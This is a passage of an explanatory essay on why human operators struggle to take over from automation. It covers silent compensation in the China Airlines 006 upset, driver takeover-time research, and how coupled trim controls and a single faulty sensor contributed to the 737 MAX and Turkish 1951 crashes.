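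Physicians knew that the controllers were easy to set up incorrectly and took their own precautions, but the researchers judged these largely ineffective.

Nobody took over from the machine in these incidents because everybody thought it was already off. Instead, the physicians counteracted the drug's effects by treating the patient, unaware that they were giving the drug. This worked, but it depended on their skill in managing symptoms of unknown cause.

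The studies started from known incidents, so they cannot show how often this happened in ordinary use. The pattern has turned up in several kinds of work, but most of the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Woods co-wrote the expert-system study, the 1993 infusion study and both statements of the two-mode argument.

### "Just turn it off"

One might argue that a reliable off switch is enough, because it is simple and lets the operator overrule the automation. Every extra control for partial corrections is one more thing to learn, and often adds another mode to keep track of. The training managers who told Woods and Sarter that pilots most needed to learn when to "click it off" seem to have held a similar view.

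The survey figure given earlier might seem to support this reply, since more than 75 percent of reported problems with overriding cockpit automation concerned reprogramming and relatively few involved taking manual control. *Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson's published version of the report that contains the figure, attributes it to "As Long as I'm in Control", a 1998 conference paper by Olson and Sarter.

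The figure shows that pilots often try to redirect the automation when they disagree with it, and that they run into difficulties when they do. It doesn't show that reprogramming is less reliable than disconnecting, because it counts only reported problems. Suppose that pilots reprogram the automation 90 times and disconnect it 10 times, and that one in ten of the reprogramming attempts and one in five of the disconnections go wrong. Reprogramming would then account for nine of the eleven problems, or 82 percent, even though its failure rate was half that of disconnecting. The real numbers could follow the same pattern.

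*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots on the same subject. Many of the pilots said that overriding the automation was too difficult, too easy, or both. An override that is too easy presumably lets a pilot switch something off by accident, so making the off switch easier to use would not satisfy everyone. The survey also found that 78.2 percent of the pilots had been surprised by automation at least once. This percentage is similar to the override figure but measures something different.

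Pilots do not always turn the automation off, even when the off switch works. Woods and Sarter heard of many incidents in which pilots spent too long trying to make one mode work when they could have changed to a more direct method. When asked why they hadn't turned the automation off, a pilot might answer that it had gone wrong and they were trying to make it follow its instructions.

This answer is more reasonable than it may sound, because the pilot still wants the result the program was meant to produce, and turning the automation off means giving that up. Olson also cites a review of research that found that people under time pressure use less of the available information and tend to lock onto one strategy. A pilot who began by reprogramming may keep doing so even when it is the wrong approach.

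The habit of "escaping" to simpler modes seems to suggest the opposite, since those pilots gave up on the complex automation when they got busy. Both accounts can be true of different pilots, or of the same pilot on different days. But we can't tell from either account whether pilots in trouble more often persist or escape.

In some situations, manual control is not realistic. Olson's example is a Category III approach, an automatic landing in visibility too poor for a pilot to land by hand. Unless the crew abandons the landing, they can correct a problem only by giving the automation further instructions.

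The crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994 shows how pilots can work against an autopilot without switching it off. During the approach, the copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to continue the landing by moving the elevator, a control surface on the tail, while the autopilot adjusted the pitch trim to raise the nose. On that version of the aircraft, pilots could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. According to Olson, the correct response was to disengage it, but the pilots could not work out what was causing the aircraft's behavior or how to respond. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

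Turning off the autopilot would have been good advice for the pilots at Nagoya if they had received it early enough. To do it unprompted, they would first have had to recognise that they were fighting the autopilot, and the struggle kept them too busy to work that out. Olson counts this kind of difficulty, like designs that physically block the pilot's inputs, as a limit on the pilot's authority. The captain is still responsible for the flight, but an off switch gives the captain the power to meet that responsibility only when it is clear that it is time to use it.

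### Is opacity enough to force a takeover?

A system can be opaque and still easy to correct. A driver who wants to go slightly slower can lower the cruise control's set speed by one notch without seeing how the system controls the throttle. The speedometer soon shows whether one notch was enough. Trial and error works here because the control is simple, the effect is quick and visible, and a wrong guess does little harm.

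The reverse case, a visible plan that the operator can't change, is worse. If the operator can't direct the automation, control is all-or-nothing even when the displays are excellent. Opacity leads to all-or-nothing control only indirectly, when the operator has controls but can't tell which one to use or what else it will affect.

In more severe cases, opacity can prevent a takeover. The infusion controllers gave physicians partial control by letting them raise or lower the target rate without giving up automatic regulation. This did not help in the incidents, because a physician who believes no drug is flowing has no reason to adjust the flow or check that the device is really off. Better feedback would have enabled physicians to adjust the flow or take over, without any new controls.

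None of these studies varied visibility and directability separately, so they can't show whether poor visibility or poor directability causes more takeovers. The comparison with cruise control suggests that opacity matters most when feedback is slow. A driver sees the effect of a wrong guess within seconds and can try again, but a pilot who changes a waypoint three hours ahead has to judge the change from what the computer displays.

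## Why do takeovers go badly?

When an operator switches off an automatic controller, the operator has to take over the corrections it was making. This is easy if the corrections are small or the operator knows what they are. Takeovers tend to go badly when the corrections are large, the operator doesn't know about them, and something else is already going wrong.

### Silent compensation

Most automatic controllers work by feedback, comparing the actual state of a process with the desired state and acting to remove the difference. If a fault slowly pushes the process off course, the controller cancels the push, hiding the fault. This is the "camouflage" that Bainbridge described. The *silent compensation* ends when the controller reaches the limit of what it can do.

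An invented example shows how the problem builds up. Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees. A fault makes the aircraft roll to the right a little more strongly every minute, so keeping the wings level requires turning the wheel one more degree to the left each minute. After *t* minutes, the wheel needs to be *t* degrees to the left, and the autopilot turns it *t* or 20 degrees, whichever is smaller.

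| Minutes since the fault began | Wheel needed | Wheel applied | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5° | 5° | 0° |
| 15 | 15° | 15° | 0° |
| 20 | 20° | 20° | 0° |
| 22 | 22° | 20° | 2° |
| 25 | 25° | 20° | 5° |

A pilot who watches only the aircraft's motion sees nothing wrong for 20 minutes. Then the aircraft starts to roll gently, as if the problem had just begun. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot at minute 25, its 20 degrees of correction disappear, and the pilot has to supply all 25 degrees in an aircraft that is already rolling. At minute 5, the pilot would have needed to supply only five degrees, with the wings level.

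### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei for Los Angeles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorder. In light turbulence, the autothrottle reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again. The outer engine on the right wing did not respond, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power.

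Thrust was now greater on the left, so the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The autopilot could not use the rudder. It could only move surfaces on the wings, and doing so turned the pilots' control wheel by up to about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
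| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 (autopilot disconnected) | about 20° left | 64° right |

Until the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft leaned very slightly to the left, away from the failed engine. Its heading changed by only about four degrees in almost three minutes. But the airspeed was falling, and the captain was focused on that. The turned wheel was the clearest sign of the growing imbalance, but pilots did not normally include it in their instrument checks, and the captain could not feel it move because his hands were not on it.

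The captain first tried to regain speed by lowering the nose through the autopilot. When the speed kept falling, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. He did not know how far the aircraft had already banked. Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to centre, removing the autopilot's correction. The recorder shows that ten seconds after the disconnection, the wheel was turned 59 degrees to the right, the direction in which the aircraft was already rolling. The captain, however, remembered trying to correct to the left.

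The aircraft rolled onto its back and then all the way round, and at one point its nose was 69 degrees below the horizon. In cloud, both pilots saw their attitude displays swing over and concluded that the instruments had failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the displays had probably been working and that the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. It had fallen about 31,500 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The crew landed at San Francisco with large pieces of the tail missing and two people seriously injured.

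This was a severe case of *bumpy transfer of control*, a takeover in which the process lurches because the operator is unprepared for its state. The autopilot's correction vanished, and the captain's inputs probably made the roll worse. Boeing's training manual described how to avoid this. After an engine failure, the pilot should adjust the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot, holding the controls firmly. The captain had not used the rudder, which would have balanced the thrust and left little autopilot correction to lose.

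The investigators named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. They thought the crew had more than enough time. The same engine had lost power on two recent flights, and those crews had restarted it and continued without further incident. But the investigators also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. More than three and a half minutes passed between the engine trouble and the autopilot's disconnection, and the aircraft seemed stable for much of that time. The autopilot reached its limit only 67 seconds before it was disconnected, and the crew had very little time left once the aircraft visibly began to roll.

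### A remark about the fuel

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) compares this accident with an incident an airline captain reported in 1987. The aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who managed the fuel, mentioned that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2.

The captain sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot and check. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported that a large amount of fuel was streaming from the wing. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

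In both cockpits, the crew at first missed the turned wheel, though it was in plain view. In one, the second officer read out a fuel reading he didn't understand, which made the captain look around. The crew already suspected that the aircraft would roll when they disconnected the autopilot as a test. The China Airlines captain disconnected his autopilot to deal with the airspeed and did not expect the roll that followed.

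Telling pilots to watch the wheel may not be enough. Norman later took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was only one replay, but it suggests that the wheel's position is a weak signal even to someone who has reason to look for it.

### The autopilot and the first officer

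Norman asks the reader to imagine two flights, one in which the captain hands control to the autopilot and one in which the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, the flying has become automatic in both cases. If an engine slowly loses power or a wing tank leaks, the autopilot corrects more and more without alerting the captain. A first officer doing the same thing would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and wonder why. The captain would then learn of the problem while it was still small.

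The autopilot and the first officer both fly the plane for the captain, but only the first officer tells the captain that the job is getting harder. Norman therefore concludes that missing feedback, not automation itself, causes the trouble.

He supports this with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach and may already have been dead. The first officer called out that the aircraft was too low and got no reply. This did not alarm him, because the captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely replied to such calls and often flew low. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four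 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

These cases show that a silent human can be as dangerous as a silent machine. They also slightly weaken the comparison, because a real first officer may be too busy or too deferential to speak up. Norman planned a formal experiment to test it, but the comparison is still a thought experiment in the 1989 paper.

The China Airlines investigators give a reason to hold automation partly responsible. If the captain had been flying by hand, they argued, he would have had to make each added correction himself and would probably have noticed the growing imbalance. Pilots get this information as a by-product of flying manually, but when they use an autopilot, a designer has to provide it. Norman's diagnosis still holds, but automation creates the need for the missing feedback.

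Designers understandably leave out feedback because, as Norman points out, the automation can do its job without it. A device can therefore pass every test of its function while giving the operator almost no information. Simply adding alarms does not solve the problem, since equipment that sounds a warning at every threshold soon becomes a nuisance. Norman thought the machines were intelligent enough to control the process but not to discuss it as a colleague would.

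### Why the operator is unprepared

With better feedback, the operator would take over earlier but would still have to carry out the takeover. This is hard partly because people have the most to keep track of when there is the most trouble. Woods and Sarter call this pattern, which also underlies clumsy automation, the *escalation principle*. A takeover usually comes at such a moment and adds the work of controlling the process by hand.

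The China Airlines crew were in this position. As the aircraft began to roll, the flight engineer was trying to restart the engine, the captain was watching the airspeed, and the first officer was asking air traffic control for permission to descend. The first officer noticed the bank when he looked up after finishing the radio call. The controller gave permission 11 seconds after the captain disconnected the autopilot, but nobody answered. Over the next minute and a half, the controller called six more times without reply.

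An operator who takes over also needs skills that automation gives few chances to practise. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the plant moved smoothly to the new level, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner.

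Fading skill also makes the original fault harder to diagnose. When a rusty operator makes a correction and the process responds badly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the equipment has failed or the correction was wrong, and then has to fix the effects of that correction as well. Bainbridge points out that something is usually wrong with the process when an operator has to take over, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to make the operator less skilled and busier.

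Besides practice, an operator who takes over needs to know what has been happening. According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand carry in their heads predictions and decisions about its present state, which take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from an automatic system within seconds has to act without this preparation.

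Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) distinguishes direct control of a machine ("in the loop") from supervision of it ("on the loop"). Barshi argues that the difficult move is from supervision to direct control, and that a silent machine gives the supervisor no sign of when to make it.

*Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) tested how well pilots could take over a system they normally leave to computers. Ten crews of working Airbus A330 pilots flew a simulated Atlantic crossing. The aircraft leaked 1.5 kilograms of fuel per second, and the automatic fuel management had also failed, which made the leak hard to recognise. The autopilot worked normally throughout, so the pilots' skill at flying by hand made no difference.

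Some crews hesitated to take over from the fuel system, waiting for further warnings or repeatedly trying to reset it. The best crew lost 41 percent of the fuel that could have leaked, and the worst lost 94 percent. The researchers projected that one crew would have landed at its chosen diversion airport with about 4,470 kilograms of fuel, while another would have run out before reaching its airport. Crews who understood how the fuel system worked tended to do better, although all the pilots held the same qualification for the aircraft. The researchers identified the helpful behaviour by comparing ten crews, so their account of what caused the differences is tentative.

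In these cases the crew chose when to take over, but an autopilot can also disconnect on its own. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 crossing the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was in steady, level flight, so the autopilot had not been masking a growing disturbance. But the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings and without the computer protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never worked out what it was doing. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

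### How quickly drivers take over

Unlike accident investigators, driving researchers can stage the same takeover hundreds of times. They usually measure *takeover time* from a Level 3 car's warning to take over until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. The *time budget* runs from the same warning until the car would reach the hazard or the limit of its automation.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Sounds and vibrations produced faster takeovers than a purely visual warning or no warning. Age had no consistent effect.

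*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. These times depend partly on how much warning drivers get, so the mean does not show how fast people can take over. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, drivers took about 2.1 seconds on average with three seconds' warning and about 3.5 seconds with 11 seconds' warning.

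The meta-analysis averaged the results of groups, so some individuals may have taken far longer than the mean, and these are the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), who helped write the meta-analysis, stress this limitation in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They also point out that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

### How much warning drivers need

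Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied the quality of takeovers. In a simulator, 57 drivers did memory tasks while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash blocking its lane, they got a warning to take over and steer around it. Each driver did this nine times, with varying traffic and memory tasks of varying difficulty.

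Nobody crashed, but some takeovers were much rougher than others. Drivers who had little time left after regaining control braked harder, turned the wheel further and came closer to a collision. Most of these measures stopped improving once drivers had about five or six seconds left. Heavier traffic also made takeovers rougher and made drivers feel less safe.

The five- or six-second figure may partly reflect differences between drivers. Every driver had the same seven seconds of warning, so those with the most time left were those who had reacted fastest. They may also have been better or more attentive drivers, in which case giving a slow driver more time would not produce an equally smooth takeover. The experiment also could not show what happens when drivers have more than seven seconds of warning.

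Most of the drivers wanted more time. The researchers summarised their preferences with a formula:

*preferred warning time* = 0.86 × *takeover time* + 6.14 seconds

A driver who takes two seconds to regain control would want a warning of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five seconds would want about 10.4. Both would use most of that time after taking the controls. Similarly, drivers in the experiments covered by the 2025 review took over in about 2.7 seconds, and the warning times the researchers recommended left an average of six more seconds to deal with the hazard.

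Liang and colleagues conclude in their review that takeovers improve as the warning gets longer but get worse if it is too long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. Researchers have not agreed on where the improvement stops. The studies in the review recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and in one of them older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### Regaining control without understanding the situation

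A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know why the car issued a takeover request. Takeover time does not directly measure *situation awareness*, which researchers divide into noticing what is around the car, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports an experiment on takeovers in two driving simulators. While the car drove itself on a motorway, 97 people read magazines, did puzzles, drank water, watched films or played Tetris. Then either the car approached roadworks and the driver needed to slow down, or a traffic jam cleared and the driver needed to speed up. The researchers asked participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, and recorded their speed, their steering and where they looked.

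Some participants took longer than ten seconds to take over, which is the limit in the rules for the automated lane-keeping system being studied. The researchers had not told them about the limit. Simple tasks such as putting the lid back on a pen could delay people.

Some of the quick takeovers were also worrying. People using a phone often kept using it after they started driving, so their takeover times were short. After the request, participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors. A driver who does this may take over quickly and keep the car in its lane without knowing whether another vehicle is alongside.

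## How does coupling between machine functions narrow the choice?

The drivers in these experiments took back control of a car whose steering and brakes worked normally. In more complicated machines, the switch that stops a faulty automatic function sometimes also disables equipment the operator needs to do the job by hand. This coupling can leave operators with all-or-nothing control even when they know what has gone wrong.

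### Two effects of coupling

Improving BPM Systems' *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) summarises Billings as saying that coupling means machine functions depend on one another in ways that are not obvious to the user, who then sees unexpected and apparently wrong behaviour. One effect is that a change in one function has consequences elsewhere that the operator did not foresee. This happened to the Boeing 757 crews who selected a parallel runway and lost their altitude restrictions, and it happens to pilots who set off an indirect mode change by turning the altitude knob.

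The other effect occurs even when the operator knows about the coupling. If two functions share a switch or a motor, the operator may be unable to stop one and keep the other. For example, if one switch controls both a room's light and a heater that has started to overheat, someone who knows the wiring perfectly still has to choose between a dangerous heater and a dark room.

Suppose a machine has four functions, A, B, C and D, and each is either on or off. If each has its own switch, the operator can choose among 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 settings. If B needs the output of A, C needs the output of B, and D needs the output of C, five settings remain: nothing, A alone, A and B, A to C, and all four. If a single switch controls all four functions, the only two settings are everything on and everything off, which is all-or-nothing control.

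| Arrangement | Settings with four functions | Settings with *n* functions | Functions lost if B has to be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | 16 | 2ⁿ | B |
| Each depends on the one before | 5 | *n* + 1 | B, C and D |
| One shared switch | 2 | 2 | A, B, C and D |

The last column matters more to operators than the number of settings, because they need access to the setting that the situation requires. Many of the 16 settings may be useless or even dangerous, and operators can often adjust a function as well as switch it on or off. In the Boeing 737 MAX, coupling removed a setting that two crews could have used.

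### One faulty sensor in the 737 MAX

Boeing added MCAS, software that could lower the aircraft's nose, so that the MAX would pitch and feel like the previous generation of 737s. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and only at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but the original MCAS relied on only one of them, according to the FAA's safety review (2020). On both accident flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. Other equipment on the left side received the same reading, so the crews faced several apparent failures before MCAS activated. Barshi and colleagues explain that as Lion Air flight 610 lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. Within seconds,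 alerts appeared because the left and right sides had different values for altitude, airspeed and the pressure used to give the controls their feel.

The crew then raised the flaps, an ordinary step after takeoff, and this armed MCAS. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain extended the flaps partway again. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed there. But the crew had no indication that the flaps were related to the problem, and raised them again.

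The pilots' corrections were also coupled to the fault. Each pilot could move the stabilizer with thumb switches on the control wheel, which drove the same electric motor as MCAS and took priority over it. Pilots use this adjustment, called *trim*, so they don't have to keep pressure on the column. But the FAA found that releasing a thumb switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still read high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later. Each new command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so if a pilot undid only part of each movement, the stabilizer ended up further nose-down each time.

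The Lion Air captain undid enough of each movement to keep the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations. He never mentioned what he was doing, and the first officer may not have known. When the captain handed over the controls, the aircraft was properly trimmed. MCAS activated again, the first officer did not trim back far enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

### The same pull with two results

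Barshi and colleagues used a formal model to analyse one small part of this system, the floor switch that let a pilot stop the motor by pulling back on the column, except during MCAS commands. They class the result as a form of mode error and call it "apparent non-determinism", because the pilot cannot predict behaviour that the designer can predict completely. They suggest a prominent display of the mode, an alert or better training. Designers could have found the conflict with a formal model like this one before the aircraft flew.

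The FAA explains the reason for the exception in its final rule on the MAX (Federal Register, 2020). An aircraft usually reaches a high angle of attack because a pilot is pulling back on the column. If pulling back had stopped the motor, MCAS could not have worked in the situations it was built for. So Boeing could not simply add MCAS alongside the older protection, and chose to suspend that protection during each MCAS command.

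### Two switches with one function

Pilots could also stop the motor with two cutout switches on the console between their seats. On 737s before the MAX, according to the FAA's rule in the Federal Register, the switch labelled "main" cut off the pilots' thumb switches, and the one labelled "auto" cut off commands from the flight control computers. On the MAX, Boeing wired the two switches in series, as a primary and a backup, so either one stopped all electric trim. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) describes the MAX switches the same way.

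| What can move the stabilizer electrically | Earlier 737s | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots and computers | Available | Available |
| Pilots only | Available | Not available |
| Computers only | Available | Not available |
| Neither | Available | Available |

The missing "pilots only" setting would have stopped MCAS and left the thumb switches working. As in the counting example, two functions with separate switches allow four settings, but only two of these remained on the MAX.

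The change made less difference in practice than it appears to in the table. The checklists for the earlier aircraft told pilots to move both switches to cutout, so a crew that followed them would also have lost the thumb switches. Satcom Guru's *connecting dots from command to action* (2019), an engineering commentary, acknowledges that no procedure told pilots to switch off only the automatic trim, but argues that doing so would have been better than using the manual wheel. With the older wiring, a pilot who had worked out the cause could at least have switched off the automatic trim alone.

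One advantage of a shared cutout is that a pilot can stop a stabilizer that is moving on its own without first working out which source is faulty. That may be the right design for a fault in the motor's electrical supply, but it works badly when the fault is in a computer and the pilot needs the motor to move the stabilizer back.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more than the Lion Air crew had. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and the Ethiopian crew had supposedly had refresher training on it. On 10 March 2019, they reached for the cutout switches 35 seconds after the first nose-down command. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gives the following sequence. Lower numbers mean the stabilizer is pushing the nose further down.

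| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer position, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | Automatic trim lowers the nose | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots trim up | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic trim lowers the nose | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots trim up | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for cutout and captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Third automatic command has no effect | 2.3 |
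| 05:41:46 | First officer tries to trim by hand and soon reports that it isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | Pilots briefly trim up electrically, twice | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic trim lowers the nose | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The cutout switches worked as Boeing had designed them to, and the third automatic command did not move the stabilizer. But the switches also froze the stabilizer at 2.3 units, down from between 4.6 and 5.9 during the early climb, and left the pilots without the motor that could have moved it back. The pilots still had a wheel beside their seats, connected to the stabilizer by cables. Turning it is slow even in good conditions. One commenter on the FAA's rule said it takes 15 turns to move the stabilizer one degree.

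The engines had stayed near takeoff power, and the airspeed shown on the captain's side rose from about 305 to 340 knots while the electric trim was off. In its Federal Register rule, the FAA attributes the high forces on the wheel to this speed combined with the stabilizer's position. Both pilots pulled back on their columns to hold the nose up.

About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the electric trim worked again, so one of the pilots must have switched it back on. The pilots made two short inputs, which added 0.2 units of nose-up trim. But restoring the electric trim had also restored MCAS, and about five seconds after those inputs it removed 1.3 units. The nose dropped, eventually to 40 degrees below the horizon, and all 157 people on board died.

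Turning off electric trim stopped the fault but also deprived the crew of the motor. Their one way around this was to hold a thumb switch until the aircraft was nearly balanced and only then use the cutout. Boeing's advice for an engine failure was also to remove the imbalance before disconnecting. The Ethiopian crew would have had to do this while dealing with a shaking column and a string of other warnings.

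The shared cutout did not make a crash inevitable. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They noticed the stabilizer moving, used the cutout switches and continued the flight with the manual wheel, according to findings from the Indonesian investigation quoted by AirInsight. The next crew did not benefit from this discovery. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists missing entries in the aircraft's log, about the shaking column and the use of the runaway stabilizer checklist, among the nine factors that the investigators thought had contributed to the accident.

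Investigators still disagree about the Ethiopian crew. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's final report gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, and that the US National Transportation Safety Board contested the report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but says that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role. This criticism has some support, because the crew left the engine power unchanged and the wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But it doesn't count against the argument about coupling, because the crew would not have needed the wheel if MCAS had had a separate cutout.

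### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Coupling can also cause an accident when the operator can switch off just the faulty function. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, with its autopilot and autothrottle on. The plane had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At 1,950 feet, the left one showed minus 8 feet, according to Reuters' *Altimeter triggered Turkish crash, says Dutch safety board*.

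The autothrottle used that reading. An autothrottle normally reduces power just before touchdown, and the Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that this one reduced power as if the aircraft were in the last phase of its landing. Lacagnina (2010), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the autopilot meanwhile kept following the approach path by raising the nose. An aircraft with idling engines can stay on its path this way for a while, but it loses speed.

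The autopilot normally holds the path while the autothrottle holds the speed, and neither can do its part properly without the other. When the autothrottle failed, the autopilot kept the aircraft where the pilots expected it to be, which made the failure harder to notice. This is silent compensation again, except that one automatic system was compensating for another.

The pilots did not react to the falling speed until the stall warning shook the control column just below 500 feet, according to a summary of the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*. Their response was uncoordinated, and they applied full power too late. The aircraft hit the ground about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people.

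The crew at Amsterdam could have disconnected the autothrottle, pushed the thrust levers forward and let the autopilot continue to fly the approach. They had the intermediate setting that the Ethiopian crew lacked, but did not realise in time that they needed it. Coupling led the Amsterdam crew to miss how one function affected another, whereas the Ethiopian crew identified the right system to stop but could not stop it without losing something they needed.

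Accounts of the Amsterdam crash differ in how much they expect of a crew. Lacagnina emphasises the airspeed indications that the pilots did not heed. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, treats the accident as an automation surprise and links it to "buggy mental models", or mistaken beliefs about how the automation works, and to the pilots' training. The two accounts can both be right, because the airspeed was displayed, but a pilot who believed that the autothrottle was controlling it had less reason to check.

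### Were these ordinary design faults?

Another possible explanation for all of this, which needs no theory of coupling, is that engineers made identifiable mistakes that well-known methods could correct. On this view, a system powerful enough to push an aircraft into a dive should not depend on one sensor, and an autothrottle should not act on a height reading of minus 8 feet when another altimeter gives a different reading.

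The repairs to the 737 MAX support this reading. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it must leave the pilots enough movement in the control column to fly the aircraft. The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. The FAA also required a working alert for disagreement between the sensors. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard but mistakenly linked it to an optional instrument, so it did not work on aircraft without it.

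The weakness of this explanation is that the mistakes were partly about coupling. In another finding quoted by AirInsight, the Indonesian investigators said that Boeing had treated the loss of one angle-of-attack reading and a false reading as independent events. The combination was beyond extremely improbable, so the system that supplied the data met its safety requirement. But a single false reading was enough to make MCAS go wrong.

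Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor stops working on one flight in 100,000 and gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. If these events are independent, the left sensor will stop working while the right one reads falsely on one flight in ten billion. A function that relies on the right sensor alone will receive a false reading on one flight in 100,000. Connecting a powerful function to the sensor makes its failures far more dangerous without making it less reliable, so an analysis of the sensor alone would miss the change.

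Sidney Dekker and David Woods have argued against treating such accidents as isolated faults. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study automation failures in nuclear power and other industries, report that Dekker and Woods explain the MAX accidents by two general mechanisms, hidden interdependencies in control software and bad inputs to systems with high authority. Skraaning and Jamieson agree with them that "the automation" should not be defined so narrowly that designers can say it did not fail. The MCAS program and the autothrottle at Amsterdam both followed their rules, but for the pilots, the automation included the sensors and everything else that determined what the aircraft did.

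Skraaning and Jamieson also cite van Paassen and colleagues, who criticise the repaired MAX for adding more conditions to a design that already relied on layers of separate rules. MCAS may now be available, already used and unavailable until the angle falls again, or disabled for the rest of the flight. Each condition makes the software safer, but together they make its behaviour harder for pilots to predict.

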